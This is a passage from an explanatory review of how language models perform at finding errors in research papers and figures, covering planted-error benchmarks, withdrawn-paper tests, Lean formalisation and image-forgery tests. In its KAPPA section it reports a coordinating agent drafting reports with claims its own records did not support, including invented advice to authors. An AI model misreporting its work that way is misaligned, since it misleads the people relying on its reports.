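Jayaram and colleagues also don't mention any safeguard against the answers being in the model's training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer than the models for which the SPOT team chose its papers, so it may have been trained on the withdrawal notices. If so, the notices could have raised the single call's score as much as the tool's, in which case they wouldn't explain the gap between the two.

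Search could explain part of the gap, because the tool's synthesis agent uses it and the paper doesn't mention it for the single call. Searching for a withdrawn paper's title would probably bring up the withdrawal notice. Nothing suggests that this happened. The search comes last, its stated purpose is to remove false claims, and the Banach space counterexample is more than a notice would normally contain. But the team could have settled the question by blocking the relevant pages, and they don't report doing so.

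### A larger test on withdrawn papers

Zhang and Abernethy did switch off web search, so that models couldn't find the authors' comments. Their study is older and tested models from May and June 2025, but its 245 test papers make it much larger than the Google test. They drew these at random from the 1,225 withdrawn papers with clearly described errors. About half are in mathematics, 29% in physics and 15% in computer science. Zhang and Abernethy filtered the papers fairly carefully. For instance, they removed those whose stated reason for withdrawal was a crucial sign error in equation 1, because many authors had given the same wording, apparently copied from an old arXiv template.

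Each model reviewed each paper once and could report up to five critical problems. A paper counted as a hit only if both graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, agreed that one of those problems was exactly the one in the author's comment. The models received the papers as PDFs and then, where available, as LaTeX, the source code most mathematicians write in. LaTeX preserves formulas exactly, but the models received it without images.

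| Model | Hits, PDF (%) | Hits, LaTeX (%) | Estimated precision, PDF (%) | Cost per paper, PDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48.2 | 50.6 | 29.5 | $0.064 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 36.3 | 35.2 | $0.157 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4 | 34.7 | 23.3 | $0.033 |
| o4-mini | 38.0 | 38.8 | 26.7 | $0.038 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0 | 24.1 | 36.4 | $0.159 |

At these prices, o3 could review all 245 papers for about $16. Claude's score was low partly because of the file format. When given PDFs, it reported no problems in 64.9% of the papers, and its hit rate more than doubled when it was given LaTeX instead.

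The precision column gives estimates from the same two graders, who read each paper and judged whether each reported problem was real. They accepted about 350 of o3's roughly 1,180 flags. But o3 found the error the author had admitted in only about 118 papers, so about 230 of the accepted flags match no admitted error. These may be real errors, or they may be mistakes shared by the two graders, both models from 2025, one of which was grading its own work. If only matches to the author's comment count, as in SPOT, o3's precision falls to about 10%.

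The hit rates are also approximate. Some comments identify only the lemma that contains a crucial error, so a model could get credit for naming a different error in that lemma. The Gemini grader could also be lenient in other ways. In one case, it rated it "extremely likely" that an unnumbered equation in a model's report was equation 13 from the author's comment. Requiring both graders to agree removes many such cases.

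Most of the papers had been online for years, so the models may have been trained on them or on their withdrawal comments. Zhang and Abernethy cite research suggesting that models rarely memorise individual documents, but still recommend testing on papers that appeared after a model's training cutoff.

### Tests on later models

Few tests of the models of late 2026 on complete proofs exist so far. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* has a benchmark from May 2026 of arXiv papers whose authors later noted that they had fixed a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition. Its unmatched flags are as hard to interpret as SPOT's, because authors may also fix errors without mentioning them. The unmatched flags therefore give only an upper limit on false alarms.

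A small test from October 2026 did include sound proofs. *SnapJudge* (2026) is mainly about detecting AI-written mathematics, but it also checks how well GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rates the severity of flaws in proofs. The model rated 17 proofs in which reviewers had pointed out a flaw, taken from withdrawn submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR, and 13 control proofs that reviewers had described as correct. On a scale from 0 to 10, it gave a score of 5 or more to 12 of the 17 flawed proofs and 2 of the 13 controls.

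The model caught 71% of the flawed proofs and raised false alarms on 15% of the others. At those rates, about four in five of its warnings would be right if half of all proofs were flawed, but only about one in five if one in twenty were. There were only 13 controls, so the false alarm rate could easily be twice as high or close to zero. Reviewers may also have missed errors in proofs they called correct.

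According to the instructions, every published proof has compressed steps and unstated conditions, so the model should judge how serious the worst problem is rather than whether there is one. This is probably better than asking the model to find errors, since it can always find some step that the author could have explained more fully.

### When the experts were wrong

An unmatched flag can also mean that the answer key is wrong, as happened in a test of theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their answers from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. AI agents solved the problems without hints, and the team compared the agents' final numbers with the specialists'.

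GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have made several mistakes, but when the team looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. The corrected solutions all matched Astra's, and it ended up with 49 of the 50 problems right.

The paper does not give the number of faulty solutions, but a post by Suvrat Raju, one of its authors, suggests the scale. In the post, quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, Raju wrote that Astra's score started in the "late eighties" and that the models, especially Astra, maintained that the experts' answers were wrong. Each problem is worth two percentage points, so a rise from the late eighties to 98% means that roughly five results changed. A few of those changes may have causes other than faulty solutions, since the team also adjusted the grading for two questions that did not fully specify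 their conventions.

This is impressive evidence of skill at calculation, but it differs from reviewing a paper. Astra worked out the answer independently instead of looking for a flaw in the experts' derivations, and the experts rechecked their own notes because the answers disagreed. An editor could use the same method on a paper whose main result is a number or a formula, at under $3 per problem. It would not work for most theorems, which have no final value to compare. It also cannot reveal an error that the model and the expert share, because nobody has a reason to recheck answers that match.

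Astra's objections were also sometimes wrong. Without web access, it solved 46 problems, and in two of its failures it wrongly labeled the problem impossible.

Something similar happened with FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains for testing models. According to notes in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI reported errors in 42%, revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. The notes do not give the overlap between the two reviews, so we can't calculate what share of the AI flags were correct, but the human total suggests that the first review did not greatly overestimate how common errors were.

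### What formalisation adds

In all of these tests, a person or another model had to decide whether an objection was correct. Formalisation can take that decision out of their hands. Someone, or increasingly a model, rewrites the definitions, the statement and the proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer program accepts the proof only if each step follows by the rules. The counterexample to the invented lemma about irrational numbers, for instance, leads to a Lean proof of this statement:

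`¬ ∀ x y : ℝ, Irrational x → Irrational y → Irrational (x + y)`

In words, the sum of two irrational numbers is not always irrational. Once Lean accepts the proof, the only remaining question is whether the formal statement means the same as the lemma in the paper. A human reader still has to judge this, which can be difficult when the definitions are complicated.

We learn much less from a failed attempt to formalise a proof than from a successful one. The proof may be wrong, but it may also use a standard theorem that nobody has yet formalised in Lean, or skip a step that a specialist would fill in without thinking. To show that a paper is wrong, one has to prove that a statement in it is false, or find the exact step that does not follow and show that it can't easily be repaired.

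*KAPPA* (2026) describes a system that checks statistics papers using Lean and a team of language-model agents. It documents three cases in which the system recorded an issue in a paper and then checked a revised version. In the largest, the correction changed the text of five results. The system rechecked only those five and reconnected them to the later results that depend on them. It closed the original issue only after a new final audit, and kept open the issues that the revision had not addressed. Human referees often have to decide how much of a revised paper to reread, whereas here the record of dependencies determines what is rechecked.

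Rechecking can be cheap. In a separate demonstration with a deliberately false lemma, the system verified the corrected version in 17 minutes for $5.06 because it had to redo only that lemma. The first pass over a paper costs more because the agents have to translate all the definitions and arguments that the results depend on.

Lean's guarantee also covers only the formal proof. People will mostly read the system's report about the proof, and in *KAPPA* the coordinating agent's draft reports contained errors in every run. Most were small, such as wrong line numbers. The serious ones were claims that the system's own records didn't support. One draft advised the authors to add an argument for a property that their paper called "well known", although none of the reviewing agents had suggested this. A separate fact-checking agent caught these errors before delivery, and the system replaced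 the invented advice with the reviews' actual conclusions.

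## Errors planted in manuscripts

Researchers can plant errors in manuscripts that seem sound to test for problems that are scarce in SPOT, such as misused statistics and flawed experimental setups. Because they know where each error is, they can also give the same manuscripts to human reviewers and compare their scores with the models'.

In an early test in 2023, Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah constructed 13 computer science papers with one deliberate error in each, and GPT-4 found 7 of the errors. With so few papers, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 81%. Xi and colleagues, including Shah, recount that GPT-4 did poorly when the prompt simply asked for a review and better when it asked for errors.

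### FLAWS: breaking a paper's main claims

Xi and colleagues automated the planting of errors for FLAWS, released in November 2025. They started with 623 machine-learning papers accepted by ICML in 2025, because a peer-reviewed paper is less likely to contain a serious error of its own. A language model listed each paper's main claims, then rewrote one or more passages so that one of the claims no longer held. They prompted the model to plant a conceptual flaw that fits the surrounding text and that a reader can detect without outside material. Using all 623 papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 4,025 errors and GPT-5 produced 9,154.

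The team then removed errors that were too easy to find. It first asked a fresh copy of the planting model to judge how hard each error was to find. It then gave the model the altered paper, explained that someone had introduced an error by breaking a claim, and asked where the error was. The team dropped every error the model located. It also dropped altered papers that would not compile into PDFs and kept at most one error per paper from each planting model. That left the 713 pairs, 448 with a Gemini error and 265 with a GPT-5 error.

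FLAWS contains only errors that the planting model missed, so the filtering partly accounts for low scores. At the last difficulty check, GPT-5 found 53% of the 1,358 remaining errors it had planted, and Gemini found 47% of its 2,971. A model that finds 39% of the errors in FLAWS might find well over half of those that the same procedure produces before filtering.

Each tested model received the PDF and could return up to ten passages, ranked by importance. An error counted as found if any of these passages matched one that the error affected. One way to match was by wording:

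$$S(x, y) = 1 - \frac{d(x, y)}{\max(|x|, |y|)}$$

Here $d$ is the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn passage $x$ into passage $y$, and the bars give each passage's length in words. Passages with a similarity above 0.5 counted as a match. For example, if the altered sentence has 15 words and the model quotes 9 consecutive words from it, $d$ is 6 and the similarity is 0.6. The calculation also compared single sentences within longer passages. Because wording can differ for harmless reasons, passages also counted as a match if a model grader accepted them.

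| Model | Found in first passage (%) | In top three (%) | In top ten (%) | Average passages listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0 | 19.2 | 39.1 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9 | 16.3 | 35.2 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 23.4 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 21.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 | 15.7 | 19.8 | 3.8 |

GPT-5 did best, but its lead in the top-ten column comes largely from listing more passages. By their top-ten scores, all five models caught between four and just over five errors per 100 passages listed. GPT-5 found twice as many errors as Gemini but listed more than twice as many passages for a person to check. In six papers out of ten, none of GPT-5's passages pointed to the planted error.

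GPT-5 also found 30.9% of the errors it had planted, although a fresh copy of the model had missed all of them during filtering. This is partly because a model's answers vary from run to run, and partly because the final scoring was more lenient than the filter, which matched passages by wording alone.

Human checks support the benchmark's basic reliability. Annotators judged 53 of 59 sampled Gemini errors and 57 of 59 GPT-5 errors to be valid. In 253 cases where two annotators agreed about whether a model had found the error, the automatic score differed from their judgment only seven times. But the score is based on which passage the model flags, not on its explanation, so a model can get credit for flagging the right sentence for the wrong reason. This could happen fairly often with errors that affect a paper's central claims, since those claims are natural targets for criticism anyway.

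### Results by kind of error

Scores differ greatly between kinds of error, which a single overall score doesn't show. *Not Search, but Scan* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for nine kinds. Its benchmark, ScholScan, contains 1,800 questions about 715 papers from 13 disciplines. Computer science accounts for 427 of the papers, so the averages mostly reflect that field.

ScholScan mixes planted and natural errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro planted errors in accepted papers from Nature Communications and ICLR by making coordinated edits in several places. Some of these edits misrepresented a cited source, which the tested model also received. Gemini also extracted errors from public reviews of rejected ICLR submissions. Ten specialists then discarded 1,700 of the 3,500 candidates and revised 1,541 of the remaining 1,800. Few survived unchanged, which is a reason for caution about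 any benchmark where a model plants errors and no person checks each one.

The questions narrow down where the model has to look. In one, the model has to assess a methods section for measurement problems. The researchers had injected calcein, a dye that marks growing bone, at a one-day interval, which is too short to measure the growth rate. An editor who already suspected the measurements might ask such a question, but the model would get less help in a general check of a new submission.

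The scoring is strict. An answer gets zero unless it identifies the target error. If it does, it can still lose points for incomplete evidence, for citing irrelevant passages and for departing from the annotated chain of reasoning. A model that finds the error, cites exactly the right evidence and reproduces the first two of three reasoning steps gets 67 out of 100. Reporting unrelated errors also lowers the score, which is multiplied by 0.81 for two of them, 0.44 for three and 0.15 for four.

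These scores are therefore only a lower bound on the detection rate. An average of 30 means that the model detected at least 30% of the errors, and it may have detected many more.

| Kind of error | Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | GPT-5, text | GPT-5, page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data handling | 56.6 | 36.7 | 26.6 |
| Sampling and generalisation | 44.3 | 26.0 | 28.2 |
| Citations | 35.6 | 30.0 | 25.3 |
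| Study design | 34.2 | 21.4 | 9.7 |
| Inference and conclusions | 28.8 | 29.8 | 25.3 |
| Measurement | 27.6 | 20.3 | 14.6 |
| Research question and definitions | 21.5 | 16.1 | 10.1 |
| Computation and formulas | 10.3 | 4.7 | 13.8 |
| Language | 8.1 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Average | 30.3 | 22.5 | 19.2 |

When given text, both models did best on errors in data handling. In one example, a paper's authors chose the inputs for a cancer-prediction model using all their data, then set some of it aside for testing. The test data had therefore already influenced the model, although the paper called the test unbiased. This common mistake is called data leakage, and the models' training data presumably included many warnings about it.

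Computation was among the worst categories, which is surprising because the strongest models in SPOT did much better on equations than on most other errors. Part of the reason is probably that Li and colleagues extracted the text with Tesseract, a character-recognition program that tends to lose the structure of formulas and tables. GPT-5's computation score nearly tripled when it received page images instead. But Gemini's fell from 10.3 to 4.6, so the garbled text cannot be the whole explanation.

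The computation errors also differ from the false proofs in SPOT. In one computation error, a laboratory concentrates a sample 200-fold and takes 200 microlitres of the result. That represents 40 millilitres of the original, but the paper gives 20. The arithmetic is trivial, and the hard part is deciding to check that number among hundreds of others.

Gemini's lead over GPT-5 is somewhat suspect because Gemini wrote the planted errors and drafted the questions. ScholScan had no filter comparable to the one in FLAWS, which kept only errors that the planting model had failed to find.

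### Experts' errors, and the cost of false alarms

People can also write the errors themselves. For each task in *SciReview* (2026), a specialist adds a few conceptual errors to an expert's research text and explains why each is wrong. The rules exclude errors that a model could catch by looking up a fact, as well as changes that make the text incoherent. The benchmark's creators then sorted the errors into an easier and a harder tier by testing them on several leading models.

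The study tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all newer than the models in FLAWS. GPT-5.4 had the highest average recall, at 62%. No model found every error in more than one text.

*SciReview* also scored the models under a rule that disqualifies a run for a single false alarm. GPT-5.4's recall fell from 62% to 10%, so about five-sixths of its original recall came from runs in which it also objected to something correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro retained 45%, and the specialists rated its reports highest overall.

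The 10% exaggerates the problem, since no editor would throw away a useful report because of one mistaken objection. But the reversal matters when choosing a model. An author checking a draft may want GPT-5.4 because it finds more errors, and authors can usually dismiss a bad objection to their own work quickly. An editor in a hurry, who may not know the subject well enough to tell good objections from bad, would probably prefer Gemini.

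### Clinical trials, with human reviewers for comparison

None of these benchmarks measures how well people detect the same errors, but a trial at the BMJ, a general medical journal, measured how well peer reviewers detect planted errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 of the journal's reviewers to groups to test whether training helped them detect errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on the failings of peer review, the researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three articles. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each article, and on average they found between 2.6 and about 3 of the nine major errors.

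In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint that extends this trial to 15 language models. The models detected 53% to 99% of the errors and the human reviewers about 27%, according to *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), a report for the Russian science magazine *N + 1*. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, while GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% of the errors and GPT-6 Luna 86%. The models' average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

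A Polish news report, Geekweek's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?*, links to the second version of the preprint and gives a range of 53% to 96%. The difference seems to depend on which manuscripts are counted, because Geekweek says Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors and up to 99% in the newer papers. The human figure of 27% may include minor errors or weight the papers differently, since three out of nine major errors is 33% and 2.6 out of nine is 29%.

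To control for memorisation, Rust's team made a second set of papers from randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. The BMJ manuscripts are old, and Schroter and colleagues published an analysis of the errors that reviewers missed, so a model could have learned the answers in training. If Opus 5.5 had relied on memorised answers, it should have done worse on the newer papers, but it did at least as well.

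This control doesn't remove every advantage. A model that has learned the 2008 list of error types can look for the same 14 in any clinical trial. It would still need skill to find them, but the human reviewers had no such list and did not know that the manuscripts contained planted errors. Measuring how much this matters would require testing the models on types of error that the 2008 study did not use.

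Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 graded the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing which model had written each one. Both graders come from Anthropic, as does the top-scoring model. Blinding helps, but models can sometimes favour a style that resembles their own, so a grader from another company would have been a useful check. But this preference could hardly explain the whole gap between 27% and 96%, particularly since GPT-6.1 Sol scored 94%.

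The models' lead over people is smaller if we consider how journals work. An editor usually has two or three reviewers, and only one of them needs to notice the error. If three reviewers each independently had a 27% chance of noticing a given error, at least one would notice it 61% of the time. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors, so the true figure would be lower. The best models would still be well ahead, but the weakest of the 15 might not be.

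Even a long list of objections can look precise when a manuscript contains 14 errors. A model that makes 20 objections and finds 13 of the errors has a precision of 65%, but if it makes 20 objections to a paper with one error, its precision can't exceed 5%.

Some of the errors may also be in the write-up rather than in the trial. The *N + 1* report lists ethical approval, biased allocation to groups and the assessment of treatment effects among the points that models can point out to an author. It adds that an error in an article does not prove that the study was unsound. If a manuscript does not mention ethical approval, for example, the authors may have obtained it and forgotten to say so.

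### A much lower score in the same month

*Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, October 2026) reports far less favourable results. Four current models, two proprietary and two open-weight, wrote a peer review of each of 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including Nature, Science and Cell. Hamroun also planted one field-specific methodological or statistical flaw in each article. The worst model detected 17.0% of the planted flaws and the best detected 60.5%.

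Of the 800 reviews of unaltered articles, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection, though these articles had already passed review at leading journals. One model made such a recommendation for only 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them. A recommendation of major revision doesn't help an editor if the model makes it for every article.

We shouldn't treat all 605 recommendations as false alarms. A reviewer can ask for major revision because an experiment is missing or a conclusion is too broad, without claiming that anything is wrong. Some of the published articles, even those in Nature, will also contain real errors. But the articles had presumably already been revised in response to human reviewers, so they should have needed fewer further changes.

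The best model in Hamroun's study missed about two in five flaws, while the best in Rust's missed about one in 25. Both studies covered clinical medicine and tested recent models, but Hamroun's articles also cover the life sciences and general science, and each has a flaw suited to its field. Rust's team used the same 14 types of error throughout, in reports of randomised trials, which have a fairly uniform structure. A model can check the same points in every trial, such as how patients were assigned to groups and who knew which treatment they got, but no short list of points would cover Hamroun's 200 articles from across the sciences.

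The number of errors per paper may matter too. A review has limited room, so a model may detect a single planted flaw but leave it out in favor of other complaints. With 14 planted errors, a review of ordinary length will probably mention several, and the errors may even make the model more likely to flag problems elsewhere in the manuscript. This is speculation, but a researcher could test it by planting the 14 errors one at a time.

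### Why scores range from 17% to 99%

Newer models are probably much better at this task, but the planted-error tests don't measure by how much, because each uses different papers and errors. GPT-5 scored 39.1% on FLAWS in 2025 and Opus 5.5 scored 96% in Rust's study a year later, but we can't tell how Opus 5.5 would do on FLAWS. Hamroun's results show that not all current models find nearly every error.

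How experimenters select the errors probably matters as much as the age of the models. Xi and colleagues removed the errors that a leading model could find, and *SciReview* used leading models to calibrate difficulty. Schroter and colleagues chose their errors for human reviewers in the 2000s, and nobody removed the ones that language models find easy. Benchmark builders have good reason to make their tests hard, because a test on which every model scores 95% can't rank the models. But the scores then measure performance on errors near the limit of a particular model's ability, and an editor would also see many easier ones.

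Scoring rules alone can change a model's published score on the same errors by a factor of four or more. GPT-5 scored 9.0% on FLAWS when only its first passage counted and 39.1% when its first ten did. GPT-5.4 scored 62% or 10% on *SciReview*, depending on the penalty for false alarms.

Finally, the models were given different tasks. FLAWS asked for errors, ScholScan also named the kind of error, and Hamroun asked for a complete review. If GPT-4's behaviour in 2023 is still a guide, asking for a complete review will lower the detection rate. Running Hamroun's 200 altered articles again with a prompt that asks only for errors would be cheap and would show how much of the gap with Rust's study comes from the instructions.

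### How planted errors differ from natural ones

A natural error usually spreads through a paper. Suppose a physicist loses a factor of two in equation 3 and derives the next six equations from it. All six carry the same error, so the equations agree with one another. If an experimenter instead deletes the factor from equation 3 of a sound paper, equation 4 no longer follows from it, and a model can detect the contradiction.

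Experimenters know about this problem, and both FLAWS and ScholScan allow coordinated changes in several places. The annotators for FLAWS saw no surface inconsistencies in the 118 errors they checked. But a model that rewrites the text cannot rerun the experiment. If it changes the methods section to describe a faulty procedure, the reported results still come from the original, sound one. An expert might notice that the results look too good for the method described. Similarly, a synthetically manipulated image may carry traces that an author's careless mix-up would not leave.

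Planted errors also depend on the model that plants them. DeepSeek, Grok and Claude each scored between 7 and 11 percentage points lower on the errors GPT-5 planted in FLAWS than on those Gemini planted. Xi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may write subtler errors or may have filtered out more of the easy ones. FLAWS also cannot include errors that neither GPT-5 nor Gemini would generate, and human reviewers could be most valuable for catching those.

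Planted errors also don't occur in their natural proportions. Each of Rust's manuscripts contains the same 14 types of error, however common or rare they are in real submissions. A model could detect all 14 types well and still perform badly in practice if most serious errors in clinical papers are of other types, such as errors in data that researchers never share.

Planted errors aren't necessarily easier to find than natural ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the author's admitted error in 39.2% of the withdrawn papers that Zhang and Abernethy tested, where it could report up to five problems. It found 19.8% of the planted errors in FLAWS, listing about four passages per paper. The two tests used different papers, fields and graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't support treating a score on planted errors as an upper limit for natural ones.

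## Duplicated and altered figures

Most image problems in research papers are of four kinds. A duplication is the same image, or part of it, presented as the result of different experiments. A splice joins pieces of different images into one. A copy-move is a region copied and pasted elsewhere in the same image, for instance to add cells to a photograph. A generated image comes partly or wholly from an AI image model. A splice may leave a visible seam, and a copy-move may leave a seam and a repeated region. A duplicated image can look perfect by itself, so a checker has to compare it with its copy.

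Most of the known cases come from biology, where photographs are often the main evidence. A Western blot, for example, shows the proteins in a sample as dark bands in parallel lanes. One paper may contain dozens of blots that look much alike, so it is easy to paste in the wrong one by accident and fairly easy to pass one off as another. But people have also searched biology papers the hardest. In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) surveyed only papers that mention Western blots, and software for finding duplicates works mainly on photographs. Reused graphs in other fields could therefore be more common than the known cases suggest.

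### How common duplications are

Bik and colleagues examined 20,621 papers from 40 journals, published between 1995 and 2014. They worked by eye, without forensic software, and found inappropriate duplications in 782 papers (3.8%). They sorted these papers by the most serious problem in each:

- Simple duplication (230 papers): two panels, meaning separate images within the figures, are identical but supposedly show different experiments.
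- Duplication with repositioning (356): two images overlap, but one is shifted, rotated or mirrored.
- Duplication with alteration (196): lanes, bands or groups of cells appear more than once, within an image or across several.

A checker that looked only for identical panels would therefore miss the worst problem in about seven of every ten of these papers. Bik and colleagues say simple duplications are the most likely to be honest mistakes, because repositioning or altering an image takes conscious effort.

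Some repeated images are legitimate. Biologists usually include a loading control, a band for a protein that every sample should contain, to show that each lane received the same amount of material. Authors may show the same control in two figures if both come from the same experiment. The team had to read the methods and results as well as inspect the images to decide which repeats were improper.

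The 3.8% applies to papers with blots and similar photographs, and is probably an underestimate for those. The team counted only duplications within a single paper and left out splices between lanes, which don't necessarily misrepresent the data. The rate ranged from 0.3% in the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which inspects figures before publication, to 12.4% in the *International Journal of Oncology*.

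### Recognising a copy and searching for one

A copy can be hard to recognise even with both images side by side. An author may have rotated, enlarged or recoloured one of them, or cropped both from overlapping areas of the same slide. The match may then depend on fine texture, such as the arrangement of a few dozen cells, which is easily lost when a system shrinks a large figure to fit a model's limits. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) point out in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* that two photographs can show different parts of one tissue sample. If the photographs don't overlap and a paper presents them as two experiments, nobody can prove the reuse from the images.

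Searching is a separate difficulty. A paper with 40 panels contains this many pairs:

$$\frac{40 \times 39}{2} = 780$$

One copy may also be rotated by a quarter, half or three-quarter turn, mirrored, or both. With eight possible orientations, checking every pair of the 40 panels takes 6,240 comparisons, before allowing for partial overlaps or changes of scale. A model given the whole paper receives all 40 panels, but nothing forces it to compare each one with every other.

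The original of a copied figure may also be in another paper. Aquarius and colleagues checked 608 animal studies of bleeding around the brain and found image problems in 239. In 133 of these, a figure overlapped with one in a different paper. A model that reads one paper at a time could not find these overlaps. The team used Imagetwin, a commercial service that compares figures with a database of about 75 million scientific images. Comparing 40 panels with every image in the database would take about three billion comparisons.

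Two benchmarks from 2026 show a model only one image or a pair of images at a time, which removes most of the search and gives a better idea of how well models recognise altered images.

### THEMIS: naming the alteration

*THEMIS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 multimodal models, including GPT-5, on 4,054 questions about figures. Only 152 of the questions come from real cases. The team drew these from 41 retracted papers that fitted its definitions, out of an initial 1,432. It made the rest from figures in published biomedical papers, for example by blending an object from one panel into another.

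The headline result, GPT-5's overall score of 56.15%, does not mean that GPT-5 got 56% of the questions right. Ma and colleagues combined five measures, two of which concern text that contradicts a figure. They first rescaled each measure so that the worst of the 16 models got 0 and the best got 1. They then subtracted a penalty for uneven performance:

$$\text{overall score} = \bar{s} - 0.25\,(s_{\max} - s_{\min})$$

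Here $\bar{s}$ is the average of a model's five rescaled scores, and the bracket contains the gap between its best and worst. GPT-5's average is about 70%, and the penalty lowers it by 14 points. A model that led on all five measures would score 100% even if it got half the questions wrong, so the overall score mainly shows that GPT-5 did well compared with the other 15 models.

GPT-5's accuracy varied with the type of forgery. In the questions on splices, copy-moves and generated images, the model saw one panel and could choose any of those three labels, "no forgery" or "not sure". GPT-5 was right on 72.7% of the copy-move questions and 43.5% of the splicing questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that copy-moves are easier because a model can use the repeated region as well as any odd edges.

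Part of the 72.7% probably comes from correctly identifying unaltered images, though. There are 242 copy-move questions but only 92 synthetic copy-moves, so the other 150 questions presumably show unaltered panels. If so, a model that always answered "no forgery" would score 62%, and GPT-5's 176 correct answers could then include anywhere from 26 to all 92 of the copy-moves. Separate scores for altered and unaltered panels would show how many it detected.

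If a model reported an alteration, it also had to pick out the affected regions. The score was the area shared by the model's answer and the true region, divided by the total area the two covered. For example, if the altered region fills four squares of a grid and the model picks four squares, two of them correct, the score is 2 out of 6, or 33%. GPT-5 averaged 24.1%, about half the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model. An editor could easily waste time on a flag that points to the wrong part of a photograph.

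For the duplication score, which is the easiest to misread, the model saw two panels and had to name every change made to the copy, such as rotation, flipping, scaling or a change of colour. If the copy is rotated and brighter, a model that answers only "rotated" gets 67%, and one that answers "flipped" gets nothing, even though it recognised the copy. GPT-5 averaged 33.3%, but we can't tell from that average how many copies it missed. Its score fell from 38% for copies with one change to 17% for copies with three, but naming three changes is harder than naming one, even for a model that recognises every copy.

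A test with degraded images gives better evidence of weak perception. Blurring the images cut GPT-5's copy-move score from 72.7% to 34.9%, and JPEG compression or rescaling cut it to about 49%. Figures often undergo both of these last two changes when they are put into a PDF. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did much worse on copy-moves, but its splicing score hardly changed under compression or rescaling, so the weakness differs between models.

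Knowledge also seems to matter. The team examined 100 of GPT-5's failures and attributed 43 to not using specialist knowledge or not recognising a known pattern of manipulation, and 37 to problems with visual recognition. A failure could count in more than one category.

### Real cases in THEMIS

Ma and colleagues ran seven of the models on the real cases. The table gives the scores of five, in percent.

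| Model | Splicing, synthetic | Splicing, real | Copy-move, synthetic | Copy-move, real | Duplication, synthetic | Duplication, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.5 | 27.3 | 72.7 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 23.2 |
| o4-mini-high | 41.5 | 9.1 | 77.9 | 60.0 | 30.3 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.4 | 9.1 | 67.6 | 80.0 | 25.0 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 36.4 | 0.0 | 77.3 | 100.0 | 16.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 40.0 | 12.2 | 42.2 |

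There are only 11 real splices and 17 real copy-moves, so GPT-5's 27.3% on splicing means it recognised three. Qwen2.5-VL recognised every copy-move but no splices, the same result a model would get by labelling every suspicious photograph a copy-move.

The duplication scores don't support Ma and colleagues' claim that performance on synthetic images is a reliable guide to performance on real ones. GPT-5 had the highest synthetic score of the seven models but came fifth on the real cases, while Gemma 3 had the lowest synthetic score and came second on the real cases. This is probably because most real duplications in the set are unaltered reuse, whereas most of the synthetic ones combine several changes. A model that tends to answer "direct reuse" would do badly on the synthetic pairs and fairly well on the real ones. Splicing is also a problem for the claim, as the seven models averaged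 37.7% on synthetic splices and 6.5% on real ones. The team acknowledges that real splices are more subtle and plans to make better synthetic ones.

### SciFigPlag-Bench: is this figure a copy of that one?

THEMIS doesn't show whether models notice copies, because its duplication score depends on the model naming the changes. Cui, Yang and colleagues tested this in *SciFigPlag-Bench* (July 2026) by showing a model two figures and asking whether one reused material from the other. The benchmark has 2,582 pairs with reuse and 2,541 without.

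The subject is plagiarism, where the copied figure normally comes from someone else's work, but a model has to make much the same visual comparison as it does to detect duplication. The team took 644 of the reused pairs from real cases, most of them documented by volunteers on VroniPlag Wiki, a site about academic plagiarism. It made the rest by copying whole figures or single panels with at most one kind of change, or by redrawing the same data as a different type of chart. To find pairs without reuse, it ran a visual search for images similar to the originals and checked by hand that they were not copies.

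| Model | Correct on reuse (%) | Reused pairs caught (%) | Look-alikes wrongly flagged (%) | Type of reuse correct (%) | Located in both figures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3 | 99.8 | 7 | 51.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.5 | 98.5 | 14 | 70.6 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.4 | 99.4 | 17 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4 | 99.0 | 30 | 65.5 | 73.5 |

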